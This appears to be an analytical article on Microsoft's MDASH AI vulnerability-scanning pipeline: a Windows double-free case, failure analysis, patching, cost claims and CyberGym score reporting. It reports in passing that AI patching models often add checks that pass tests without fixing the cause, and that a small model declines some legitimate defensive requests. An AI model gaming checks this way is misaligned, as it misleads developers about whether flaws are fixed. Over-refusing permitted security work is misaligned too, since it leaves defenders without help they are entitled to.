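CVE-2026-33824, the flaw mentioned earlier, is in IKEEXT, the Windows service that sets up encrypted connections. IKEEXT keeps a record of each connection. One field in the record holds the address of a separate 16-byte block of memory, which contains an identifier sent by the other computer.

At one point, IKEEXT copied such a record byte for byte. This duplicated the address but not the block itself, so two parts of the program were each responsible for releasing the same block. Both released it when they finished, an error called a double free.

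In a double free, a program releases the same memory twice. The second release can free memory that is already in use for something else, and an attacker may be able to exploit the confusion to run code. Suppose the library lends out lockers, and a clerk copies one visitor's locker slip for another visitor. When the first visitor leaves, the staff empty the locker and assign it to someone new. When the second visitor returns the copy, the staff empty the locker again and throw out the newcomer's belongings.

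The evidence was in six source files, which Microsoft labels A to F:

- **File A** made the faulty copy.
- **File B** was where the shared address originated.
- **File C** released the block when it shouldn't have.
- **File D** released it again, but also contained a correct version of the same kind of copy.
- **File E** filled the block with data from the network.
- **File F** directed incoming messages and read the block after its release.

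Each of the six files looks reasonable on its own, because programs routinely copy records and release memory. The problem is visible only when someone follows one block of memory through all six, which is why the index and call graph from the prepare stage matter so much.

The most revealing evidence was the correct code in file D. Immediately after copying a record, it took the extra step needed to keep two owners from sharing a block. The code in file A omitted that step. Microsoft designed its auditor agents to make this kind of comparison. They don't need a written rule about how IKEEXT should manage memory, because they can infer the rule from one part of the code and detect that another part breaks it.

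The debaters then had to consider whether the flaw mattered in practice. An attacker could reach it only on machines configured to accept this kind of connection, such as virtual private network (VPN) servers, and not on every machine running the service. A developer could fairly have objected that many computers were safe, but the flaw was still reachable on others.

The double free also suited the prove stage because AddressSanitizer can detect this type of error and, unlike another flaw in the same announcement, it didn't depend on two events happening at almost the same moment. Microsoft says MDASH debated, deduplicated and proved the findings in this group, but it hasn't published the record of each stage for the double free. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April's Patch Tuesday.

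Microsoft uses the case to argue that a single model would miss such flaws. Its post explains why that might happen but doesn't report a test in which a single model missed one. The argument is convincing for a model that sees one function at a time, but less convincing for a single capable agent that can open files, search the code and compare what it finds, which could also have noticed the difference between files A and D.

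### Where the pipeline loses flaws

In June, Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* analysed the 52 of 1,507 CyberGym tasks that an improved version of MDASH had failed. MDASH failed 8 in the scan stage, 10 in validation and 34 in proving.

**Scanning** failed when MDASH searched the wrong part of the code. CyberGym gives the system the source code and a short description of the flaw, but some descriptions are vague. In one task, arvo:53536, the description explained that the program didn't check the size of its output after finding a "tag", but it named no file or function. That wasn't enough to locate the flaw in a large codebase with many modules. In a May analysis of the earlier version, 82% of the findings that targeted the wrong area of code also came from tasks with vague descriptions that named no file or function.

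**Validation** failed when debaters rejected a real flaw. In arvo:3569, an auditor correctly suspected that the program used memory after releasing it, but wrote only that there would be a risk "if any destructor or cleanup code" released the memory. The debaters found no such code and dismissed the report. When Microsoft reran the task with the newer model GPT-5.5, the auditor named the exact line that led to the release, which gave the debaters a specific path to check. So the original failure was partly the auditor's, though Microsoft counts it under validation.

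**Proving** failed most often because the program needed a complicated input file, such as a video, a font or a PDF. The file had to be valid enough for the program to accept it and still contain whatever triggered the flaw. In other tasks, the agents ran out of time while building the software, or crashed their own copy of a program but not the benchmark's copy, which had different settings.

Task arvo:61902 shows how an agent can sometimes get around the difficulty. MDASH needed an audio file that would trigger a flaw in a decoder, which seemed to require a detailed understanding of the audio format. Of three models that Microsoft later tried in the prove stage, only GPT-5.5-Cyber succeeded. It added code to the program to display an important value, then kept adjusting the file to raise that value until it exceeded 128, which was much simpler than working out the format.

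The breakdown probably understates how often MDASH would miss flaws in ordinary use. On a real codebase, nobody supplies a description of the flaw, so scanning is much harder. The score also counted any crash as a success, so the 52 failures exclude tasks in which MDASH missed the intended flaw but triggered another. Even so, Microsoft says proving is the main bottleneck on both real software and the benchmark.

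Microsoft proposed several remedies:

- **Reusing fuzzing tools:** OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that runs fuzzers on open-source software, already has instructions for building each project and collections of sample inputs. MDASH could use both to build proofs. Microsoft didn't do this on CyberGym because the samples might have included the answers.
- **Covering more kinds of code:** Some programs include code that other tools generate, such as lex and yacc, which produce code for reading structured text. MDASH handled these poorly, so Microsoft is extending its analysis to them.
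- **Demanding clearer reports:** Microsoft plans to refine the agents' instructions, require them to use a fixed structure and check their output for speculation. This should help with cases such as arvo:3569.

The OSS-Fuzz remedy will do less for Windows and other private software, which will still need plugins or new test programs.

Newer models also helped. When Microsoft reran the 52 failed tasks with them, MDASH solved 19 to 23, depending on which model built the proofs. Some of this improvement may have been luck, because an agent can fail a task once and succeed on the next attempt. Microsoft didn't report retrying the tasks with the old models, which would have shown how much of the gain came from trying again.

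### From a finding to a fix

To help get flaws repaired, Microsoft connected MDASH to the tools developers already use. On GitHub, a validated finding appears as an alert, either beside the proposed code change or in the project's security tab. In Azure DevOps, another Microsoft development platform, it can create a task for an engineer or hold up a build. Kim said Windows developers had also added MDASH to their automated build process, and that Microsoft often uses this kind of scan before releasing software.

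Findings also go to Microsoft Defender, the company's main security product, which helps teams decide what to fix first. Defender shows whether the affected program is reachable from the internet and whether it handles sensitive data. It links findings to running programs by matching the packaged programs in a customer's cloud to the GitHub projects that produced them, according to GitHub's *Code-to-cloud risk visibility with Microsoft Defender for Cloud is now generally available* (2026). Kim says Perception goes further by checking whether each flaw MDASH finds exists in the software the organisation actually runs, taking into account how its network is connected.

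A list of unfixed flaws, some with working proofs, would be very useful to an attacker, so Microsoft lets organisations restrict who can see and act on the findings.

MDASH can propose fixes itself. Developers can also use GitHub's Copilot Autofix, which drafts patches for security alerts, and the Copilot cloud agent, which carries out programming tasks. Microsoft says these tools generate, assign and validate the fixes. Support has been more limited on Azure DevOps, where Microsoft (2026) began a small private preview of Autofix in June. The preview covered a selection of alerts from CodeQL, Microsoft's code-analysis tool, for common problems such as passwords left in code. A team on Azure DevOps would not necessarily have received a drafted patch for a flaw MDASH found.

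Microsoft hasn't explained in detail how it validates a patch. In the AI Cyber Challenge, most systems relied on rerunning the proof of concept and the project's ordinary tests. Team Atlanta also asked a language model whether the patch addressed the root cause.

A bad patch can pass the basic checks. Suppose someone repaired the library's program by rejecting names of exactly 17 characters. The original proof of concept would stop working and visitors with short names could still sign in, but an 18-character name would get through. To guard against this, two other teams briefly fuzzed the repaired program, looking for inputs that still caused trouble.

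Zhang and colleagues tested two simpler patching agents on the competition's 63 planted vulnerabilities. They gave each agent a working proof of concept and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that was already old at the time. One agent repaired 31 of the flaws, and the second repaired 33. Two reviewers checked the patches by hand because some incorrect patches had passed every automatic test. The review took two person-weeks, too long for a company that fixes hundreds of flaws a month.

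More recent models also struggle with difficult repairs. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password-manager company 1Password tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious and complex CVEs. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route to the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. They often fixed only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests without addressing the cause.

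The same mistake could have happened with CVE-2026-33824. A patch could have stopped the program from releasing the memory a second time but left two records with the same address, so the program might still have read the block after releasing it. To prevent such mistakes, Mierczuk and colleagues recommend that engineers who know the code supervise AI patching.

The six cases were deliberately difficult, so they don't show how often models fail on routine flaws. The researchers also didn't test MDASH. MDASH's agents have some advantages, including a description of the flaw that has survived a debate and, in many cases, a proof of concept, but neither guarantees a complete repair. Kim's team also wants to test patches against full exploits, a more demanding check than seeing whether a program still crashes.

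The best evidence of repairs outside Microsoft comes from the Linux kernel. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes how researchers at FORGE Labs used MDASH to investigate the kernel and sent 59 reports to its developers. The reports led to 33 CVEs and 38 fixes that maintainers merged into the official code. The researchers also demonstrated eight exploits that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it. The merged fixes show that developers with no stake in MDASH found many of its reports worth acting on. They are weaker evidence about its patches, because the count doesn't separate fixes written by MDASH from those written by people.

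## How work is divided between models, and the claim of halved cost

MDASH's agents can use different language models. Suleyman and Gallot write that Microsoft designed MAI-Cyber-1-Flash to handle "up to 90% of all tasks", leaving GPT-5.4 for the 10% that are exceptionally hard. Engineers call this division of work routing. It saves money if the cheaper model can do most tasks well and the system can identify the rest.

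### How MDASH might decide which tasks are hard

Microsoft hasn't published its rule for deciding which tasks are hard. Systems with several models commonly use one of these methods, or a mixture of them:

- Fixed roles: engineers choose a model for each type of agent in advance.
- Prediction: a program estimates how hard a task is before any agent starts it, perhaps from the size of the code or the type of flaw.
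- Escalation: the small model tries first, and the large one takes over if it fails or gives an uncertain answer.

Escalation means paying for two attempts at every hard task. Giving each model a fixed role avoids this, but the small model then handles any hard case that falls within a routine role.

Microsoft's statements are compatible with any of these methods. Its engineers can change models through a setting, which would suit fixed roles. A disagreement in the debate stage could also trigger escalation. The Decoder's *Microsoft launches its own cybersecurity model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* describes the small model as passing tough cases to GPT-5.4, which sounds like escalation, but Microsoft's wording is less specific.

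MDASH may use GPT-5.4 to build proofs of concept. Microsoft's model card leaves this task out of its list of work the small model can cover, though the list may be incomplete. MDASH's failures on CyberGym also came mostly from the prove stage, so using GPT-5.4 there would make sense.

The most damaging routing errors would be the ones nobody notices. When the small model can't build a proof, the failure is obvious and GPT-5.4 can try instead. But if the small model misses a flaw in the library's sign-in code and reports nothing wrong, a system that escalates only failed or uncertain tasks would never send that code to GPT-5.4. Microsoft could measure how often this happens by having GPT-5.4 re-examine a sample of the code that the small model passed as safe, but it hasn't published such a test.

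Refusals are easier to detect, but they also cost money. Microsoft made MAI-Cyber-1-Flash cautious about ambiguous requests, including some with a legitimate defensive purpose, so GPT-5.4 may have to do work that the smaller model declined.

### Why 90% and 80% are different figures

The model card also gives an 80% figure, which is easy to confuse with the 90%. Microsoft reports that replacing "80% of the existing models" in MDASH raised its CyberGym score from 88.4% to 95.95%. The 80% can't be a share of distinct models if the previous configuration was the one with three models, because 80% of three isn't a whole number. It is probably a share of the places in MDASH that call a model, such as the individual agents.

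Both figures could be correct, because some agents work more often than others. If MDASH had exactly 100 agents and 80 of them switched to the small model, those 80 might perform nine tasks each during a scan and the other 20 might perform four each. The small model would then handle 720 of the 800 tasks, or 90%.

Neither figure measures the share of computation or cost. CBINEWS reports that at the launch Suleyman said 90% of "queries", which may be yet another unit, since an agent can query a model many times during one task. The 90% is also a maximum, given the words "up to", and the share could be much lower on a codebase full of complicated file formats. Microsoft hasn't published the actual share for any scan.

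### Half the cost of what?

Suleyman and Gallot's most precise version of the claim is that the new combination costs 50% less than Microsoft's best previous offering in MDASH. That previous offering used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex, so the claim compares two versions of the same system.

Microsoft's other versions of the cost claim are broader. Two days after the launch, Suleyman (2026) wrote in *Optimizing the frontier performance curve* that the system had beaten Mythos by 12 percentage points "at 50% of the cost".

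| Where the claim appears | What Microsoft claims | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Launch post, main text | A 50% saving | The best previous version of MDASH |
| Launch post, opening | World-class performance at 50% of the cost | "Leading models", unnamed |
| Product page | Comparable performance at 50% of the cost | "Leading models", unnamed |
| Suleyman's later post | A better score at 50% of the cost | Apparently Mythos |
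| Model card | Most of the workflow at "a fraction of the cost" | Third-party models |

The new system can cost half as much as both the old MDASH and Mythos only if those two cost the same, which would be quite a coincidence. More likely, Microsoft measured the saving against the old MDASH and then described it more loosely. None of these pages gives a cost for Mythos.

A system with more than 100 agents, some of which argue with one another, may be an expensive way to search code, so halving its cost doesn't necessarily make it cheaper than a single capable agent. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini used Claude Code, the company's general coding agent, to find several remotely exploitable flaws in the Linux kernel. To support its headline, Microsoft would need to compare the costs of running MDASH and such an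 agent on the same code.

It is also unclear whether by "cost" Microsoft means its own expense in running the models, the list price of the tokens or the customer's bill. It may be the first, since Suleyman's post gives the savings from several of Microsoft's other models as reductions in GPU costs. He also says Microsoft can run MAI-Cyber-1-Flash on H100s, which are older and cheaper than Nvidia's newest chips.

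In the posts and model card that make the claim, Microsoft leaves out most of what an outsider would need to check it:

- the price or running cost of each model
- the number of tokens each model uses per task
- the share of spending that goes to GPT-5.4
- the cost of a scan, or of each confirmed flaw
- whether the saving comes from CyberGym or from scans of real products
- whether it includes the computers that build and run the software under test.

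### What a saving of half implies

The Decoder links the 50% saving directly to the small model's 90% share of tasks. But that share alone can't determine the saving, because some tasks cost more than others.

A simple calculation shows what else matters. Set the cost of a scan with the old configuration at 1, and let H be the share of that cost spent on tasks that stay with the large model. The small model does everything else at k times its old cost. If the new total is half the old one, then:

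k(1 − H) + H = 0.5

k = (0.5 − H) / (1 − H)

The table shows this calculation for three values of H. The figures are illustrative, not Microsoft's data, and assume exactly 10% of tasks are hard.

| Cost of a hard task, compared with a routine one | H | k | k if the small model tries every task first |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The same | 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 3.9 times | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 9 times | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

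If hard tasks cost no more than routine ones, the small model would still cost 44% as much as the models it replaced. That would be surprisingly expensive for a model with only 5 billion active parameters, unless it used far more tokens.

Hard tasks probably cost more than routine ones, since an agent trying to trigger a flaw in a video decoder may have to rebuild the program and revise its input file many times. The old configuration also included GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper model that presumably did some of the routine work. Routine tasks therefore probably made up a smaller share of the cost than of the workload.

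Under these assumptions, this explanation fails if each hard task had cost more than nine times as much as a routine one, because a 50% saving would then be impossible. At exactly nine times, the small model would have to be free to halve the total.

If the small model did its tasks at a tenth of their old cost, H would be about 0.44, and each hard task would have cost roughly seven times as much as a routine one. GPT-5.4 would account for 89% of the new bill, so even if Microsoft's own model were free to run, the bill would fall by only another 11%. Further savings would depend mainly on OpenAI's model becoming cheaper or on MDASH using it less.

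The last column of the table covers escalation, where the small model also adds cost on tasks it then hands over. The equation becomes k + H = 0.5, so the small model has to be cheaper for the same saving.

The calculation also assumes that GPT-5.4 costs the same as before on the hard tasks, that there are no other expenses and that the number of tasks doesn't change. The last assumption may well be wrong. In the earlier example of the debate stage, a good debater left 17 findings and a poor one left 71. With the poor debater, MDASH would have to try to prove more than four times as many findings, possibly using its most expensive model, so a cheaper debate could make the whole scan more expensive.

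Microsoft made a much larger claim about the successor model in November. According to Microsoft's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on CyberGym-E2E at less than 2% of the cost per task. TrustList gives the list prices that Microsoft used in its cost comparison:

| Price per million tokens | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | Larger rival on Azure |
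|---|---:|---:|
| Input | $0.10 | $10 |
| Cached input | $0.01 | $1 |
| Output | $0.50 | $50 |

Cached input is text that the model has recently processed and can reuse at a lower price. In every row, Microsoft's price is a hundredth of the rival's. If both models had used the same number of tokens of each type, Microsoft's model would have cost 1% as much per task as the rival. A cost just under 2% of the rival's would mean that Microsoft's model used nearly twice as many tokens, which would fit with the rival having half the reasoning budget.

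The 2% figure compares one model with another, while July's 50% compared two complete configurations of MDASH, so the new figure doesn't mean that a scan will soon cost 2% of what it once did. If GPT-5.4 is still used for tasks that made up 44% of the original bill, no small model can bring the total below 44% of that bill.

### Why the cost of a confirmed flaw matters more

A security team pays for scans in order to find and fix real flaws. A low cost per task is little help if the reports are wrong or the important flaws are missing. A more useful measure is:

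cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of the scan + cost of checking its reports) / number of real flaws confirmed

A hypothetical scan costs $1,000 and produces 20 reports. An engineer spends $100 worth of time on each report and confirms that 16 describe real vulnerabilities.

| Scan | Cost of scan | Cost of checking | Real flaws | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | $1,000 | $2,000 | 16 | $187.50 |
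| Half the price, same results | $500 | $2,000 | 16 | $156.25 |
| Half the price, worse results | $500 | $2,000 | 10 | $250.00 |

If a scan at half the price finds just as many real flaws, the cost per confirmed flaw falls by only 17%, because most of the money goes on checking the findings. If it finds six fewer, each confirmed flaw costs a third more than before. That increase understates the loss, because an attacker could get in through one of the six missed flaws and cause damage costing far more than the $500 saved.

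Every CyberGym task contains a known flaw, so the benchmark doesn't measure how many false alarms MDASH would raise on ordinary code or how long engineers would need to deal with them.

MDASH's proofs of concept could reduce costs more than cheaper models would, because they make reports quicker to check. If proofs halved the cost of checking in the original scan, the cost per confirmed flaw would fall to $125, a bigger saving than halving the price of the scan would bring.

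Engineers' time also limits how much a company gains from finding more flaws. The security company Forescout argues that disclosure processes lasting months or years are becoming difficult to sustain as AI finds flaws faster. Even a cheap scan is of little use to a team that already has more reports than it can handle.

Cheaper scanning still helps a team that can keep up. Microsoft says it optimised the model for "broad and frequent security scanning". At half the price, a company could scan twice as much code for the same money, or scan the same code twice as often. More frequent scans could catch a new mistake before the software reaches customers, when it is usually easier to fix.

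### What customers pay

Microsoft's launch post, product page and model card don't give a price for MDASH scans. Customers can use MAI-Cyber-1-Flash only through MDASH, which runs as a code scanner within Microsoft Defender, according to MeriTalk. The price may therefore depend on how Microsoft packages the scanner with its other security products, as well as on the cost of the models.

Aragon Research's *Microsoft Copilot Cyber updates will be costly* warns customers about the price of Security Compute Units, the units in which Microsoft bills for some of its security AI. But the warning comes in an analysis of Perception and doesn't establish a price for MDASH.

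The list prices of the successor, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, give a rough idea of model costs. A program of 25,000 lines contains about 250,000 tokens, so 100 agents that each read it once would process about 25 million. Without caching, this would cost $2.50 with MAI Cyber 2 Flash and $250 with the larger rival. A real scan would also include the agents' output, repeated attempts and any work by a larger model. TrustList notes that Microsoft's figures describe the cost of offline tests, not what customers pay.

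Spending limits in tests outside Microsoft are another reference point, but they aren't measured costs, and the tests didn't include MDASH. On CRSBench, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 with a limit of $30 per trial found nearly all the flaws that ordinary fuzzers had found, plus others.

In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, each team had a budget of about $2,500 per project, with 37% for language models and the rest for cloud computing. For a team that used its whole budget, halving the cost of the models would have reduced the total by only 19%. If Microsoft's 50% covers only the models, the saving on a complete MDASH scan could also be much smaller, because MDASH has to build and run the software it tests.

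## What the CyberGym scores measure

Microsoft's 96% score comes from CyberGym, a benchmark of known vulnerabilities that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released in June 2025. Microsoft has published three scores for the July configuration of MDASH, ranging from 86.3% to 96%, each based on a different definition of success.

### What a task involves

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built the CyberGym benchmark from flaws that Google's OSS-Fuzz service had found in open-source programs written mainly in C and C++. For each flaw, they identified the change that fixed it and kept the code from just before and just after it. They then used GPT-4.1 to turn the programmer's note about the fix into a short description of the flaw.

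In the standard setting, called level 1, the system receives the description, the unfixed code and a copy of the unfixed program that it can run as it works. It must use these to produce a proof of concept. The median description is 24 words long, while the median codebase has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines.

One task concerns a program that reads MNG files, a format for animated images. According to the task description, the flaw is in the function ReadMNGImage and appears when one section of the file is shorter than five bytes. An agent running GPT-4.1 searched the code for that function, worked out how the section was laid out and found a sample MNG file. It then built a malformed file, but the program didn't crash. The program crashed after the agent added a single zero byte to the file.

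CyberGym grades an input by running it on the versions of the program from before and after the fix. The input must crash the earlier version but not the later one. Both versions contain sanitizers such as AddressSanitizer, so memory errors cause a crash.

The second run is needed because large programs often have several flaws. If an input crashes both versions, it has probably triggered a flaw other than the one described. Alternatively, the fix may have been incomplete, which Wang and colleagues found in fewer than 20 cases.

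### Why this is easier than finding an unknown flaw

At level 1, the system is told that a flaw exists, what kind it is and often roughly where to look. A team scanning its own software has none of this information, and much of the code it scans may have no serious flaws.

The benchmark's other levels show how much extra information helps. Level 0 removes the description. Level 2 adds a record of which functions were running when the program crashed, and level 3 adds the fix. Adding the description, which is a couple of dozen words long, nearly tripled GPT-4.1's score, from 3.5% of the flaws reproduced at level 0 to about 9.4% at level 1.

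Reproducing a known flaw is still useful because vulnerability reports often come without a proof of concept. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a vulnerability. Models that did better on the benchmark also seemed better at finding new flaws. When the researchers ran two models on the latest versions of 431 projects without any vulnerability descriptions, GPT-5, which was better at reproducing known flaws, found 22 previously unknown ones, and GPT-4.1 found 7.

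That evidence covers only one broad class of flaw, memory errors that a fuzzer had already triggered and a sanitizer can detect. CyberGym has no tasks about weak cryptography or web applications that show one customer another customer's records.

### Three ways to count a success

Suppose the library's sign-in program were a CyberGym task. The task's description would be that the program copies a visitor's name without checking its length, and the fix would reject names longer than 16 characters. The program has a second flaw that nobody has noticed. If a visitor asks for book number −1, the program reads memory outside its catalogue and crashes.

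A very long name would crash only the unfixed version. A request for book −1 would crash both versions, because the fix didn't touch the catalogue. The three scores treat these inputs differently:

| What the system does | Any-crash | Target | Final-submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds only the book request | Success | Failure | Failure |
| Finds both inputs and submits the book request | Success | Success | Failure |
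| Finds both inputs and submits the long name | Success | Success | Success |

In August, Suleyman and Gallot gave MDASH's result on each measure. The task counts below are calculated from their percentages:

| Score | MDASH's result | Approximate number of tasks, out of 1,507 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Any-crash | 96% (95.95% before rounding) | 1,446 |
| Target | 90.4% | 1,362 |
| Final-submission | 86.3% | 1,300 |

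In about 84 tasks, MDASH crashed the program but never triggered the flaw it was supposed to reproduce. In roughly 62 more, it produced a suitable input but didn't get credit for its final choice. Some of those choices may not have been bad, because Microsoft says it also filtered out doubtful crashes that CyberGym's grader might have accepted.

The system can't run the fixed program to check that it has chosen the right input, so it has to judge by comparing the crash with the description. In the library's program, a crash in the catalogue code should be a warning that the input has nothing to do with names. Tencent (2026) designed its CyberGym entry with this problem in mind. Its software monitors agents during long tasks and reminds them to return to the assigned flaw if they start pursuing nearby crashes instead.

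Any-crash is the easiest of the three measures, but a crash through an unintended flaw can still be valuable. A security team would want to know about the catalogue flaw too. In tests by Wang and colleagues, AI agents produced 759 inputs that crashed the fixed programs. Only 35 of these still crashed the latest versions, and they led to about ten distinct vulnerabilities that nobody had reported.

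The most relevant score depends on the job. The final-submission score is the closest match for checking whether a particular report is correct. The any-crash score is closer to a general search for flaws, although the system still has a description indicating where to start.

### How Microsoft came to clarify its score

Microsoft was already using the term "any crash" in June, when it explained that MDASH's latest score included flaws other than the intended ones. The term was missing from the July announcement, in which Suleyman and Gallot wrote that MDASH with the new model scored 96% on CyberGym, "+12 pt above Mythos".

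CyberGym introduced final-submission scoring that same month. On this measure, the leaderboard gave MDASH 86.3%, nearly ten points below the figure Microsoft was advertising.

On 13 August, Microsoft revised the announcement. It replaced the 12-point claim with statements that the 96% was an any-crash score and that the system "outperforms Mythos on the CyberGym leaderboard". It also added definitions of the three scores at the end. Microsoft didn't say why it made the changes, but the most likely reason is the gap between its headline and the leaderboard.

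The correction was incomplete because Microsoft kept the bar chart comparing its 95.95% with its rivals' much lower scores, as well as the sentence about beating Mythos, Gemini and GPT. A reader who looked at the chart but didn't read to the end would still see only the original comparison.

### How much of the lead remains

The four rivals in the chart are OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Their scores are probably target scores, the percentage of target vulnerabilities a system reproduced, since that is the benchmark's standard measure. Wang, Shi and colleagues' *CyberGym* website used it to rank systems in May.

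The evidence that rivals' scores are target scores is stronger for some models than for others. Mythos 5 has the same 83.8% in Microsoft's chart as on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% appeared in June in 快科技's *OpenAI“抓虫AI”登顶测试榜 能发现漏洞更能一键打补丁* (2026), before final-submission scoring existed. CyberGym's makers highlighted the model's progress the next day in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol's score is slightly higher on the leaderboard than in the chart. The only reason to assume a target score for Gemini is that this was the usual practice.

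The table shows how MDASH's lead, in percentage points, changes with the score that Microsoft uses for its own system:

| Rival | Rival's score in the chart | Lead using any-crash | Lead using target | Lead using final-submission |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | 10.4 | 4.8 | 0.7 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 12.2 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 12.4 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | 83.2% | 12.8 | 7.2 | 3.1 |

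If the rivals' figures are target scores, the target column gives the fairest comparison of the three. On that basis, MDASH led by about 5 to 7 points, or 72 to 109 tasks, which is about half the lead Microsoft advertised.

The number of attempts could also affect a system's score. The rules on CyberGym's website in May allowed several attempts at each task and counted a success if any of them worked. A system with a 60% chance of solving a task in one attempt has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in three. Microsoft doesn't say how many attempts were behind the scores for MDASH or its rivals.

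The chart also compares MDASH, a whole system, with rivals that it lists as single models. A customer choosing between complete products would learn more from comparing MDASH with other systems built to find flaws.

### Where the leaderboard stands

Several such systems have overtaken MDASH. It was first in May, but by late August it had fallen to fourth, according to TrendAI's *Ranked First on CyberGym*. The security company, which had just taken first place itself, listed these results:

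| Rank | System | Builder | Score |
|---:|---|---|---:|
| 1 | AESIR | TrendAI | 97.0% |
| 2 | Sangfor AI | Sangfor | 93.2% |
| 3 | Whitzard | Fudan University | 91.2% |
| 4 | MDASH | Microsoft | 91.0% |
| 5 | Wiz Atlas | Wiz | 90.9% |
| 6 | DoGNAVY | DARKNAVY | 90.8% |
| 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 84.5% |
| 12 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 83.8% |

The top of the table changed quickly. DoGNAVY was third on 5 August, according to IT之家's *国际 AI 安全榜单 CyberGym 今日放榜* (2026), but sixth by the end of the month. Third place and sixth were 0.4 points apart, or about six tasks. TrendAI's lead over the previous leader was much larger, at nearly four points, according to Gibson's *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026).

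TrendAI says its 97% counts only inputs that crashed the vulnerable program but not the fixed one. If so, its target score was higher than even Microsoft's any-crash score. But TrendAI reached it over 60 rounds of development, during which its system stored successful inputs and reused them as starting points for related tasks. Reusing inputs makes sense for a company scanning real software, but it makes the score hard to compare with that of a system that starts each task from scratch.

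MDASH's 91.0% is puzzling because it matches none of the three scores in Microsoft's clarification. On 14 August, *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二* (江, 2026) also placed MDASH between Whitzard and Wiz, so the ranking wasn't a mistake by TrendAI alone. A score of 86.3% could not have put MDASH in that position.

One explanation is that the leaderboard had two entries for MDASH, one from before the new model and one from after. TrendAI listed only selected systems and left out seventh and eighth place, which must have scored between 84.5% and 90.8%. A second MDASH entry with 86.3% would fit there. If so, the leaderboard mixed scores from old and new scoring methods, and small differences between systems mean even less.

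### Whether the new model raised the score

In the model card, Microsoft credits MAI-Cyber-1-Flash with the rise from 88.4% to 95.95%. The 88.4% score dates from May, and by June MDASH had already scored 96.55% without the new model.

Microsoft rebuilt the pipeline between those two scores. MDASH became better at separating the code under examination from code that only provided context, and at spotting where an attacker's data could enter. Microsoft also made the call graph more reliable. It kept the same models as in May so that any gain would come from these changes. Georgia Tech's *Taesoo Kim in Tech Times* connects the 96.55% score with the Build conference on 2 June, eight weeks before Microsoft released its own model.

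The June version solved 1,455 tasks by the any-crash measure and the July version solved 1,446, so the score fell slightly after the new model arrived. The nine-task difference could easily be due to chance, but it doesn't support the claim that the model raised the score. The model card's comparison would make sense only if Microsoft had put the new model into the old May pipeline, which it doesn't claim to have done.

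When Microsoft announced the 88.45% score in May, it didn't say which type of score it was, but called it the highest on CyberGym's leaderboard, about five points above the next entry. The leaderboard then ranked systems by target vulnerabilities reproduced, so the 88.45% was probably a target score, while the 95.95% was an any-crash score. On the target measure, the rise from May to July was only about two points.

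The leaderboard's unexplained 91.0% may complete the picture. In July, MDASH's target score was about 5.6 points below its any-crash score. If the gap was the same in June, the target score then would have been 91.0%:

| Version of MDASH | Any-crash | Target |
|---|---:|---:|
| May: original pipeline, earlier models | Not published | 88.45% (probably) |
| June: rebuilt pipeline, same models | 96.55% | 91.0% (inferred) |
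| July: MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | 95.95% | 90.4% |

The inferred figure could be wrong, but the pattern is plausible. If it is right, the rebuilt pipeline raised the score by about 2.5 points and the change of models lowered it by about 0.6. Most of the apparent rise from 88.45% to 96.55% would then come from a change in scoring rather than the rebuilt pipeline.

If the May figure was instead an any-crash score, the pipeline accounts for all eight points, and Microsoft compared two different measures when it claimed to have led the leaderboard in May. Either way, the new model didn't produce the improvement. Microsoft could settle the matter by running the same pipeline with the old and new models and publishing all three scores for both.

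A small drop in MDASH's score would still be a good result for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash. If such a small model took over most of the work and MDASH solved only nine fewer tasks, Microsoft got nearly the same performance for what it says is half the cost.

### What newer models added

Microsoft reran the 52 failed tasks with newer models in June. In the first trial, it added GPT-5.5 to the models that find and check flaws and used Claude Opus 4.6 to build the proofs. It then passed the findings from that trial to two other models:

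| Model that built the proofs | Tasks solved, out of 52 | Projected any-crash score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 19 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 21 | 97.9% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 23 | 98.1% |

Microsoft attributes most of the gain to the scan stage's findings, which were more specific and so easier to check and prove. The choice of model for the prove stage made less difference, and Microsoft cautions that the sample is too small to show which model is best at that stage.

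The projected scores optimistically assume that the newer models would also solve every task the older ones had solved. If the newer models solved 20 of the 52 failed tasks but failed 20 that the older ones had solved, the total would stay the same, yet rerunning only the failures would suggest a gain of 20. Microsoft would need to rerun all 1,507 tasks to measure the actual change.

MDASH had only 3.5 points left to gain on CyberGym, so no model could have added much to its score. An increase of one or two points therefore doesn't show that models matter little once the system around them is good. The newer models solved between 37% and 44% of the remaining tasks, which would be a large improvement if it held up in a full run.

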